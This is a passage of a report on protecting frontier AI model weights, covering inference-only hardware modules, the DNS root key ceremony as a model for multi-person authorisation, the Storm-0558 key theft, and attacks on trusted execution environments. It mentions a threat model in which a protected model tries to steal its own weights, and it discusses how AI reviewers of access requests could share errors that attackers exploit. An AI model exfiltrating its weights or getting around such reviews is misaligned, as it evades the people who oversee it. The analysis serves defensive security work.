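The limit does not establish how many answers an imitator needs to make a good copy of the model's abilities. No known proof does, and one may be impossible for a generally useful model. A customer can use a signature without learning how to make another, but a good answer to a hard question is both the product the customer paid for and an example an imitator can train on.

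Developers therefore have to rely on measures that make misuse harder, such as checking who their customers are, limiting how much each can ask and looking for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Bond and Anderson describe a similar control in machines that sell prepaid electricity. A tamper-resistant processor in each machine counts sales and stops them at a credit limit until the supplier sends an encrypted message to reload it, so a thief can sell only a limited amount. A module that held weights could stop in the same way after a set number of words, which would be especially useful in a data centre that the developer does not control.

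### A device that only runs the model

The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose would accept only a minimal set of commands. If it had three, for example to load a model, run it and erase it, there would be 243 possible sequences of five commands. A tool like Tookan could check a formal model of that interface exhaustively. The module would therefore be well suited to formal verification of security properties, which the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked ninth in importance, just behind the module itself.

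The interface would resist extraction of the weights far better than it would resist distillation.

Another objection is that developers do more than run models. The training, fine-tuning and interpretability work that Thiergart and colleagues would keep inside their enclaves also needs direct access to the weights. A device that can only run finished models might seem to leave out the most important work at a lab that is close to automating its own research.

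These jobs are hard to fit behind a narrow interface because they move so much data. Interpretability researchers study the numbers that pass between a model's layers. If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 one-byte numbers per token, that is a megabyte per token, about 200,000 times the size of the text itself. At 250 kilobits a second, the data for one token would take 32 seconds to leave the module. Training is harder still, because each step can change every weight, which the module's write-once store would not allow.

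The best reply is that automated research is largely inference. A model that designs experiments and writes code is answering requests, mostly with text. Thiergart and colleagues' design already runs AI models' experiments outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level plans, which less capable models elsewhere on the network would implement. An inference-only module could therefore serve a large part of this work.

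It would also protect the copies of the weights that are hardest to guard. A developer might train a model at one site and run it at dozens, some owned by cloud companies. With modules at the sites that only run the model, the developer could concentrate its guards, vetted staff and signed-code rules on the few sites where people train and study it.

Designers could move more of the work inside the module by adding commands, such as one that fine-tunes the model on supplied data and keeps the result there. That would be convenient, but each new command would have to be safe in combination with all the others, and the history of the CCA suggests adding them slowly.

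The reply does not cover training. A module can protect weights only after they are loaded into it, so the training site and all its checkpoints need protection at least as strong as the module's.

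## Key ceremonies and the authorisation of access to weights

Even if a hardware security module has a perfect enclosure and accepts only three commands, people still decide which model it loads, which machines may receive the key that decrypts a weight file, and when to make an exception. A thief can bribe one of those people instead of attacking the module.

Owners of important keys reduce this risk with M-of-N control, which requires any M of N named people to act together before an operation can proceed. They usually apply it in key ceremonies, most of which happen in private. But the ceremony for the internet's domain name system (DNS) is public, and its operators publish the rules, scripts and hours of video.

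### What the root key signs

The DNS turns a name such as example.com into the address of a server. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can reject forged answers. Each level of the DNS authenticates the keys of the level below it. The root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .org, has no level above it to authenticate its keys, so every resolver that checks signatures keeps its own copy of the root's public key.

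The DNS root zone has two signing keys. Verisign, the US company that maintains the zone, uses the zone signing key for everyday work. The key signing key signs only the root's current public keys, including Verisign's. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after the key signing key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. Staff use the key about four times a year and keep the HSMs that hold it in safes the rest of the time. An intruder on ICANN's network would find no active root key, unlike the intruder at DigiNotar, who could use keys that were always active.

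### The sites and the people

ICANN has two complete facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each has one safe for the HSMs and another for the smart cards that activate them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides control of them among different roles.

| Role | What the person controls | Needed for a signing |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The script, and one of the two keys to every officer's deposit box | 1 |
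| Internal witness | Entry to the ceremony room, which the administrator cannot enter alone | 2 |
| Safe controller, equipment | The combination of the safe with the HSMs | 1 |
| Safe controller, credentials | The combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Crypto officer (seven per site) | The other key to their own deposit box, which contains their smart cards | 3 |
| System administrator | Repairs to equipment | 1 |
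| Recovery key share holder (seven in total) | One share of the key that decrypts the backups | 0 |

Signing with the root zone key takes at least nine people. Nobody may control both safes, and no safe controller or crypto officer may serve both sites. The crypto officers and share holders come from the wider technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to belong to separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.

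The share holders are needed only in a disaster. If ICANN lost the HSMs at both sites, it would still have encrypted backups, and any five of the seven holders could rebuild the key that opens them. The usual method for splitting a key this way relies on geometry. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives the holders the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, but countless lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the secret. A five-of-seven scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

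The officers' cards use a different form of M-of-N control, in which the HSM keeps the signing key whole and does not use it until three officers have presented their cards.

### A signing, step by step

IANA's two documents and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) give this picture of a normal signing.

1. Before the ceremony, Verisign sends a file with the keys it wants signed for the next quarter. The ceremony team computes the file's hash and confirms it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
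2. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together. The rules forbid anyone to be alone there or in the safe room.
3. The safe controllers open the two safes. Staff take out an HSM and a laptop that has no stored operating system of its own and starts from a DVD, which nobody can rewrite between ceremonies.
4. Each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and removes a sealed bag of cards.
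5. Three officers insert their cards one at a time, and enough officers must stay in the room for as long as the HSM is active.
6. The signing software checks that the file follows on from the previous quarter's. A Verisign representative known to the participants may also read the hash aloud.
7. The HSM signs, staff copy the result to portable media, and the officers' session ends.
8. Everyone watches the equipment and cards go into new sealed bags and back into the safes.

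A witness initials and times each step on the script. The PIN for all the cards is 11223344, and IANA prints it in the policy. A shared, public PIN is probably sensible because fourteen volunteers who attend rarely would eventually forget a private one, and the protection comes from the boxes, the bags and the people watching.

The resulting signatures cover a whole quarter, which IANA divides into nine slots of about ten days. Each slot has its own signature, valid for no more than 21 days. Verisign can then work alone until the next quarter without ever having the key signing key.

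IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows how much of a key ceremony outsiders can check. The ceremony began at 1 p.m. on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo and was scheduled to last four hours. IANA posted footage from three audit cameras, the script with handwritten notes, the logs of the HSM and laptop, and the laptop's operating system with its hash. Most of the effort goes into establishing that the right people are using the right equipment. Judging by the log file names, the four signing runs began within 16 minutes of one another, about two hours after the start.

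IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to watch online and lets a few observers attend. Viewers can see whether anyone departs from the script, but they cannot see inside the HSM, so they depend on its maker and its certificate. Departures from the script, called exceptions, are common. In LACNIC's *DNS root key signing*, a crypto officer describes the first ceremony without an exception in their two years of service. IANA records each exception as an incident, while outside auditors look for failures of the controls. IANA (2026) reported that the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key found no such failures.

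The officers' main contribution is to prevent ICANN from misusing the key without being detected. The locks could not physically stop ICANN's own staff if enough of them conspired, because the procedure lets staff force open a safe or deposit box when someone loses a combination or key. But forcing a box leaves damage that its officer would notice, and a hidden ceremony would leave gaps in the seals and logs.

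### The arithmetic of three out of seven

The ceremony needs three of a site's seven officers, so it fails if five or more are absent. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance of exactly five absences is 21 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.017%. Six or seven absences add very little, so the total chance of failure is about 0.02%.

If each of the seven officers independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that exactly three are is 35 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>4</sup>, and the chance that three or more are is about 0.003%. Other thresholds give very different results.

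| Rule | Too few people turn up | Enough corrupt people to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 15 |
| 2 of 7 | 1 in 156,000 | 1 in 490 |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 480 million |
| 7 of 7 | About 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 trillion |

A quorum of three of seven is a good compromise for a quarterly ceremony. Five of seven suits the backup shares because recovery is rare, ICANN could wait for a missing holder, and a thief with five shares and a backup would have the key itself.

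The figures assume that each officer's absence or corruption is independent of the others'. At four ceremonies a year, a 1 in 5,700 chance of having too few officers means one such failure in about 1,400 years. In 2020, two consecutive ceremonies had problems.

### The locked safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony was due, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found a fault that shut them out of one of the safes. The next day, IANA announced that the contents were secure and that the ceremony could move to Culpeper if necessary (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Work on the safe began on Friday 14 February. Late on Saturday, Davies (2020), who headed the IANA functions, wrote that the team had opened the safe, was installing a new lock and would start the ceremony within hours.

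The officers' keys would not have helped with a jammed lock. The delay was harmless because ICANN had a replica site and Verisign did not need the new signatures until April. A company that waited until the last day to renew an approval would have had to accept an outage or skip part of the procedure.

The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, in April 2020. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four community representatives sent their deposit box keys to staff, who acted for them. According to The Register (2020), ICANN had also considered drilling out three boxes. It moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, where the staff were, and produced signatures covering nine months instead of three because nobody knew when travel would resume. Two weeks earlier, IANA had amended its policy to allow this, on condition that ICANN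 kept the later signatures in secure storage until closer to their use.

The HSM still received three cards, so the ceremony satisfied the rule that the device enforces. But one organisation's staff held everything they needed to activate the key, and the outsiders could only follow remotely. That was a reasonable emergency decision, and ICANN announced it beforehand, but a private company could make the same exception without anyone outside knowing.

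The ceremony is far more likely to fail because one event keeps several officers away than because they are absent independently. If there is even a 1% chance in any quarter that something keeps everyone at home, the ceremony fails more than 50 times as often as estimated in the table. The same is true of corruption. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a single government has leverage over three officers is about 30 times the estimate that assumes independence. Choosing officers from separate organisations helps, and choosing them from different countries would help against a government.

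### Changing the key and the HSM

Changing the DNS root key is harder than changing most keys because resolvers worldwide must receive the new one first. ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017 but postponed it two weeks beforehand. CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), by a Verisign author, supported the postponement after research on which keys resolvers trusted. The change went ahead exactly a year late, with few problems.

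The second change came about partly because the maker of IANA's HSMs was leaving the business with no successor product, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) announced in April 2023. The devices could not transfer the key to another maker's HSM. IANA still generated a new key on the old model that month, then abandoned it and generated another in April 2024 on a different model, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7.

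ICANN's old HSMs had FIPS Level 4 certificates, and the new ones are a Level 3 design. *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (ICANN, 2024) gives two reasons for the change. Level 4's constant monitoring relies on a battery, which can fail while an HSM lies in a safe. ICANN would also respond to a break-in that reached the HSMs in the same way at either level. This reasoning is sound for a device in a guarded safe but weak for one in someone else's data centre.

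ICANN also accepted two smaller compromises. It planned to generate the key while the new HSM model's validation was still under review, assuming the certificate would arrive before the key came into use. The new HSMs use the same card credentials at both sites, so only the deposit box keys now restrict an officer to one site.

The second change took place on schedule on 11 October 2026, at 14:00 UTC. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, reports that ICANN confirmed the change four days later and was still assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages, but it did find an administrator whose mail servers could no longer look up signed domains and a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

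At the August ceremony, staff had the HSM produce signatures for going ahead with the change, postponing it or backing out of it, so that reversing course after a failure would not require an emergency ceremony. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Staff will then destroy it during a ceremony at each site.

### Storm-0558

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, linked the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

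The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a signed token that its services accept in place of the password, so anyone with the key could sign a token for somebody else's account. This key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made its business email service accept its signatures too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion from its own logs and told Microsoft.

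Microsoft created the key in 2016. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alerts for old keys, so this one still worked in 2023.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that a system crash had copied it into a file that the hackers later found, an explanation the Unmitigated Risk blog repeats. In March 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that it had found no such file. The board reported that Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the theft happened.

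Rotating the key would have helped whichever hypothesis is correct, because regular rotation protects against thefts that the owner never discovers. If Microsoft had retired the key in 2021, a copy stolen before then would have been useless for forging tokens in 2023.

The key's age is only part of the explanation, though. ICANN originally planned to change the root key every three years, but each of the first two signed for about eight, longer than Microsoft's key had existed. The root keys stayed in HSMs, and a public record shows every time staff took the HSMs out. An investigator who suspected a theft could review video of a few dozen occasions instead of working through 46 hypotheses. IANA's policy rightly singles out "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" as completely unacceptable.

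### Which decisions about weights deserve a ceremony

Developers load weights too often to hold a full key ceremony each time. A service that ran 1,000 copies of a model and reloaded each one weekly would perform about 143 loads a day, or one every ten minutes. If each load required nine people for four hours, as at the root, the ceremonies would take more than 5,000 hours of work a day. A quick approval by two people would be practical, but staff who approve a request every ten minutes soon stop reading the requests.

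The root's two keys suggest a better arrangement, in which people meet rarely to set limits and machines work within them. For weights, the attestation-based key service described earlier would handle routine loads, and ceremonies would be for deciding which machines the service trusts and for a few other acts.

- **Creating, replacing or destroying a master key.** One careless copy at creation undermines every later protection.
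- **Changing the release policy**, meaning the list of machines and software that may receive the data key. Someone who can add an entry to the list can have the weights sent to a machine of their choice, with every later step looking legitimate.
- **Exporting weights**, whether to a new site, a cloud company or a researcher who needs a readable copy. The developer cannot recall a copy once it is out.

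The key that signs the release policy is the closest equivalent to Microsoft's stolen key, because a thief could use it to forge permission to access the weights. It should stay in an HSM that is normally off, and the developer should replace it on a fixed schedule. Replacing the master encryption key helps only if the developer also destroys every copy of the old one, because the old key can still decrypt any backup stolen earlier.

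The developer can avoid the problem that ICANN had with its HSM maker, because it only has to rewrap the data keys under a master key in the new HSM and doesn't have to update any resolvers. It should still test the migration while its current supplier is in business.

Expiry dates would also carry over well. If each release policy expired after three months, an entry added for a temporary project could not remain for years. The drawback is that a missed ceremony would stop the service, so the developer would need a second site, signatures prepared in advance and a previously approved policy to fall back on. Otherwise, staff under pressure to restore service will create a permanent way around the rule.

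IANA's courier rules would suit exports of model weights. New DNS root keys travel between IANA's sites as encrypted copies in sealed bags, and if anyone loses track of a bag, ICANN must treat the key as compromised and never use it. A developer carrying weights between sites on drives, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for large transfers, could encrypt each shipment with its own data key, send that key separately, and delete it if the drive went missing.

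### The rules that developers have published

Anthropic lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar rule, requiring several people to approve any grant of access to the storage that holds research model weights. These are good rules, though neither company has published enough to show how many people can approve access or how often they refuse.

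Requiring two people to approve access gives less protection as more people become eligible. If each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that a particular pair are both corrupt is one in 10,000. But if any two of 50 engineers can approve a request together, the chance that the 50 include at least two corrupt people is about 9%. If 45 engineers can make requests and a separate group of five must approve them, the chance of a corrupt person in both groups is under 2%. A developer gains more from a small, separate group of approvers than from adding names to a shared list.

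These figures overstate the risk from ordinary crime, because the corrupt engineers would still have to find each other. The figures are more realistic for a government, which could recruit both engineers and put them in touch.

Thiergart and colleagues would apply their two-person rule to heavily vetted staff. Their draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Vetting for the top two includes interviews with the candidate and referees, and restrictions can continue after someone leaves. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they would work in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to protect against the attacker the draft is designed for, or whether governments would have to help.

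None of these arrangements includes outsiders like the root's crypto officers. Two employees have the same employer, and often the same manager, who can press both of them to approve something. A developer could share control of a few acts, above all changes to the release policy, with outsiders such as auditors or trustees. Outsiders might delay urgent work, but the delay would be tolerable for a few scheduled decisions a year. Each outsider also gives a foreign government another person to approach, but someone who holds one card of several cannot export anything alone. Outsiders would be a poor choice for approving everyday access.

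### When the reviewer is an AI

Many requests for access to weights will soon come from AI agents, and developers will be tempted to have other AI systems review these requests. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among AI security priorities and the secure weight module eighth.

An AI reviewer can read every request with consistent attention, but using several may add little protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves 1% of malicious requests. If their errors were independent, three reviewers would all approve one malicious request in a million. If the second and third each approve half of the malicious requests that the previous reviewer approved, all three would approve one in 400. Three copies of the same model could make such similar mistakes that they are barely better than one.

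Mixing suppliers may not solve this, because models from different companies have much of their training data in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used exam-style questions and older models, so it is weak evidence about today's security reviews, but a developer should assume that errors are correlated until its own tests show otherwise. An attacker can also increase the risk by rehearsing against a similar model and submitting only a request that gets through.

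Thiergart and colleagues' threat model includes the possibility that the protected model will try to steal its own weights. A copy of that model, or a closely related model, is therefore a bad choice of second approver for a request to move those weights.

The safest arrangement lets AI reviewers refuse a request or raise an alarm, but never counts their approval towards the required number of people. Adding AI reviewers can then only make the rule stricter, even if they all make similar mistakes. The human approvers should also look at the original request, because if they all rely on the same AI-written summary, a misleading summary can fool them all.

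## Attesting where weights run and how compute is used

When a server requests the key to a model's weights, the key service must check whether that server is on the release policy's list. Attestation provides better evidence than the server's own description, because the processor signs a report with a key that no other machine should have, whereas an intruder could program any computer to send the same description.

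Outsiders could use similar reports to check how a company or government uses its AI chips. This is harder because the party being checked owns the chips and can open them.

### From the factory to the weight key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) obtains the key to a model. The process has six steps if we add the manufacture of the chip as the first.

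1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The developer has to trust the manufacturer not to keep a copy or certify a fake chip.
2. When the server starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash of the start-up code, the operating system and the program that will run the model. The developer has to trust the chip's designers to have measured everything that matters.
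3. The program generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key in a report with the measurements and signs the report. The developer has to trust whoever runs the data centre to stop anyone from extracting the signing key.
4. The server sends the report to the key service, along with the wrapped data key. The service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurements against a list of expected values. The developer has to trust the people who wrote the list and the code that does the checking.
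5. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The server's other software passes the message along but cannot read it, provided the TEE really does hide the private key.
6. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model. The developer has to trust the people who wrote and built the program, because the report identifies a program without showing that it is safe.

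Pattern Labs and Anthropic would let every party read the program's source code. With a reproducible build, in which the same source always compiles to an identical file, each party can also check that the approved measurement matches that source. This is manageable because the program only has to load and run models, so one version could serve many models and rarely change. A developer could plausibly approve new versions at scheduled ceremonies.

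The developer also has to remove old versions from the list. If it retires a version because of a security flaw but leaves it on the list, an attacker who controls a server can start the old version, exploit the flaw and read the weights, and the report would still be genuine. The service must also refuse any program running in debug mode, which lets an outsider observe the program as it runs.

A developer can run the key service in three places. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but the developer then has to write the code that checks reports, which is easy to get wrong. A service inside a TEE can generate the master key and never release it, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic think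 RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would have to run without interruption to keep its key.

One suggestion for particularly risky models is to keep the key service offline until someone needs to load the model, much as ICANN keeps the HSMs that hold the DNS root key in safes between key ceremonies.

### What an HSM can attest about a key

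Under PKCS #11, a device records whether it generated a key and whether the key has ever been exportable, and users cannot edit those records. Many HSMs can sign a statement containing them, which anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificate. A company that issues code-signing certificates can ask a customer for such a statement as evidence that a particular device generated the customer's key and never exported it, without having to be present.

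An HSM's attestation can cover a key's whole life because the key can stay in one device throughout. By the time a server attests, a model's weights have already passed through a training cluster, checkpoint storage and perhaps researchers' machines, but the server's report covers only the program it is running at that moment.

To make a comparable claim about weights, a developer would have to train the model inside TEEs and keep the reports from every machine that held a checkpoint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise this possibility for models that need SL4 or SL5 but don't describe a design. Their easier alternative is to harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights once an encrypted version is ready. That is worth doing, but nobody can prove afterwards that no other unencrypted copies existed.

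The developer can still claim that the master key protecting the weights has never left the HSM. An honest announcement would specify that this applies only to the key, since readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the model.

### Four published attacks on TEEs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in a protected area of an ordinary Intel processor. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* examines two products that relied on SGX after researchers had found flaws in it.

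PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, used SGX to hide the keys that decrypt them. Researchers ran it on a PC whose processor had a known, unpatched flaw and extracted the PC's attestation keys, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. The service that supplies disc keys accepted the forged reports and sent the keys. A developer's key service would be vulnerable to the same attack by someone trying to steal a model.

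Secret Network is a blockchain designed to keep transactions private, and every computer that validated transactions held the same master key inside SGX. The researchers bought an inexpensive PC with a known flaw, joined the network by following the public instructions and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. The network was therefore only as secure as its least secure computer. A developer that runs one model on thousands of servers has a similar problem, since each server holds a large part of the weights or all of them.

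The SGX.Fail researchers used flaws that software updates could fix. In autumn 2025, two groups published attacks on the hardware itself. One group, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published WireTap, covered in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and later TEE.fail, summarised in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The other, led by KU Leuven with the University of Birmingham, published Battering RAM. Besides SGX, these attacks affected Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) instead of one program.

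| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs the machine's attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to memory that should have been off limits |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | From Intel, the key that certifies a machine's reports; from AMD, signing keys used inside a protected virtual machine |

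In all three, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which leaks information.

Chuang and colleagues trace this weakness to Intel's decision to give up some of SGX's memory protection so that it could support 1 TB. The earlier version for PCs had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 MB. A TEE for a frontier model needs roughly 1 TB, so going back to the old design is not an option. Intel told the researchers that no update could change the encryption in existing processors.

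Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement that also covers WireTap and Battering RAM, repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. SecurityWeek reported that neither company seemed concerned about Battering RAM, because it requires physical access.

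That position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff and worries about hackers or other tenants, but much less so for a developer that puts its weights in someone else's building because the hardware is supposed to keep the owner out. Before TEE.fail, published work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. A cloud company's technician could afford the new version. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The KU Leuven team warns that maintenance staff could carry out its attack without leaving a trace. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 accelerators, a technician would have enough time during each of the five or six daily repairs.

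### What one leaked signing key is worth

A key service accepts any report with a valid signature, so a thief who has a signing key can forge reports that the service will accept. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". With the key from one Intel machine in good standing, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any computer.

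They also ran work on an Nvidia GPU with no protection and still passed Nvidia's own attestation check, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Each report was valid on its own, but the check did not establish that the processor and the GPU were in the same machine.

The damage depends heavily on which chips the developer's policy accepts. Suppose a developer has 2,000 servers and a million similar processors are in use worldwide. If the policy accepts any genuine, up-to-date processor, a thief can extract a key from any of the million, including one bought second-hand and opened at home. If it accepts only the processors in the developer's own servers, the thief has to reach one of those. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting lists of accepted processors, or checks that the hardware is in a known cloud company's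 data centre.

A list of approved chips is inexpensive and limits the harm from a leaked key more than any other single measure. The developer must record each processor's identity on arrival and update the list after each replacement. The list does not help when a technician extracts the key from a listed server, so the key service should also refuse requests from outside the data centre's network.

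### Revocation

The manufacturer can revoke a leaked key. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* explains that Intel signs a key for each processor partly so that it can withdraw its approval later. But someone has to discover the leak first, and nobody has a reason to look for one if the attack leaves no trace.

When a flaw affects a whole type of processor, the manufacturer can stop approving every machine that lacks the patch. This also locks out honest customers who are slow to update, so manufacturers hesitate to do it. The flaw that exposed Secret Network became public on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to stop approving unpatched machines on 7 March 2023, then moved the date up to 29 November 2022, with the cutoff for many popular servers and desktops in January 2023. According to SGX.Fail, makers of PCs and servers took almost two months on average to release updates for such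 flaws.

Secret Network blocked all new machines on 4 October, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem, without waiting for Intel. But the makers of PowerDVD continued to accept outdated PCs, since few people will update their computer's firmware to watch a film.

A developer with its own key service can refuse keys to unpatched machines on the day a flaw becomes public. If the flaw affects half its servers, the developer may lose half its capacity for weeks, so it needs to decide in advance which services to shut down. Without such a plan, managers will be tempted to keep accepting unpatched machines.

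Revocation also comes too late for weights that a server already has. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a server that passed in January could still be running the model in March on a processor that would no longer qualify. Repeating the check every hour would add very little overhead and would let the developer cut off such servers quickly, but it could not recover a copy made in the meantime. A thief who already has the encrypted weight file needs only one successful false report, because the same data key decrypts that file wherever it is stored.

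### Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Nvidia calls TEE protection confidential computing, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for it on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of accelerator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the protection on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, has to operate together with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, using technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

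Blackwell still depends on the main processor's TEE. Thiergart and colleagues pointed out this gap in their draft SL5 standard in March 2026, five months after TEE.fail showed how cheaply someone with physical access could defeat those processors' TEEs. TEE.fail does not report reading a GPU's protected memory, but a thief with a false attestation report would not need to, because the key service would send the data key to an unprotected machine, where the thief could read the weights.

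The best remedy is for the accelerator to attest for itself and decrypt the weights where the main processor cannot read them, as Thiergart and colleagues would require. The published attacks on server memory would then be largely irrelevant to the weights, though someone could still attack the accelerator's own memory.

Frontier models also need many accelerators at once. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several of them. They expected Nvidia to add this support in its next generation, and noted that Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

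Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in January 2026. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that partners were due to start selling it in the second half of the year. Nvidia says its protection covers the whole rack, including the 72 GPUs, 36 Nvidia Vera processors and the switches that connect them. This is an advance in protecting weights because a 1 TB model fits easily in one rack.

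A verifier now has to check more than 100 devices and establish that they all belong to the same rack. Otherwise an attacker could use reports from devices elsewhere, as TEE.fail did. Nvidia's talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June included attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system in its list of challenges. Checks can also fail for harmless reasons, such as outdated firmware. If each of the 108 chips has a 0.1% chance of such a failure on a given day, about one rack in ten will fail that day. The operator will then want a way to make exceptions, which an attacker could also use.

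The published attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, so they do not carry over directly to the Vera processor. That is not evidence that Vera is stronger until independent researchers have tried similar methods on it.

Attestation-gated key release is now an ordinary product feature. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) describes a design for running a company's private model on someone else's machines. The design puts each workload in a hardware-isolated virtual machine, combines the attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, and releases the model's key only if both pass. Companies including Red Hat, Intel and Fortanix worked on the design.

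The slowdown from confidential computing seems tolerable. According to Nvidia, the main delay during inference comes from encrypting each batch of work sent to the GPU, so the slowdown is greatest for small jobs and shrinks with larger batches. Adoption outside AI companies is still partial. VentureBeat cites a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, in which 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were running trials.

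### What an outside verifier would want to know

While a developer checks servers to protect its own model, a regulator or rival government would check the developer to find out which chips it has, where they are, how much computing went into a model, and which model is running. The table separates what is usable today from what is still a proposal.

| Question | Available now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
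| Is this a genuine chip? | Signed reports from current accelerators | Reports that hold up when the chip's owner is the attacker |
| Where is it? | Checks that a machine is in a known cloud data centre | Chips that prove their location by timing signals |
| Which chips work together? | Encrypted links across a rack | Hardware limits on the size of a cluster |
| How much training took place? | The developer's own records | A signed count from each accelerator |
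| Which model is it? | A program in a TEE that signs a hash of the weights it loaded | A signed history linking that hash to a training run |

O'Gara and colleagues discuss location checks as a way to enforce US export controls, since there is evidence of large-scale smuggling of AI chips. If a trusted landmark sends a chip a request and receives a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Real networks are slower, so the estimate is rough, but it could distinguish Texas from Shanghai. The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's signing key, because another computer near the landmark could then reply while the chip is elsewhere.

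O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between accelerators so that a chip could exchange data only with chips that hold the right keys. Whoever issues the keys could then limit the size of a cluster. The same encryption would protect weights in transit, which gives developers their own reason to want it.

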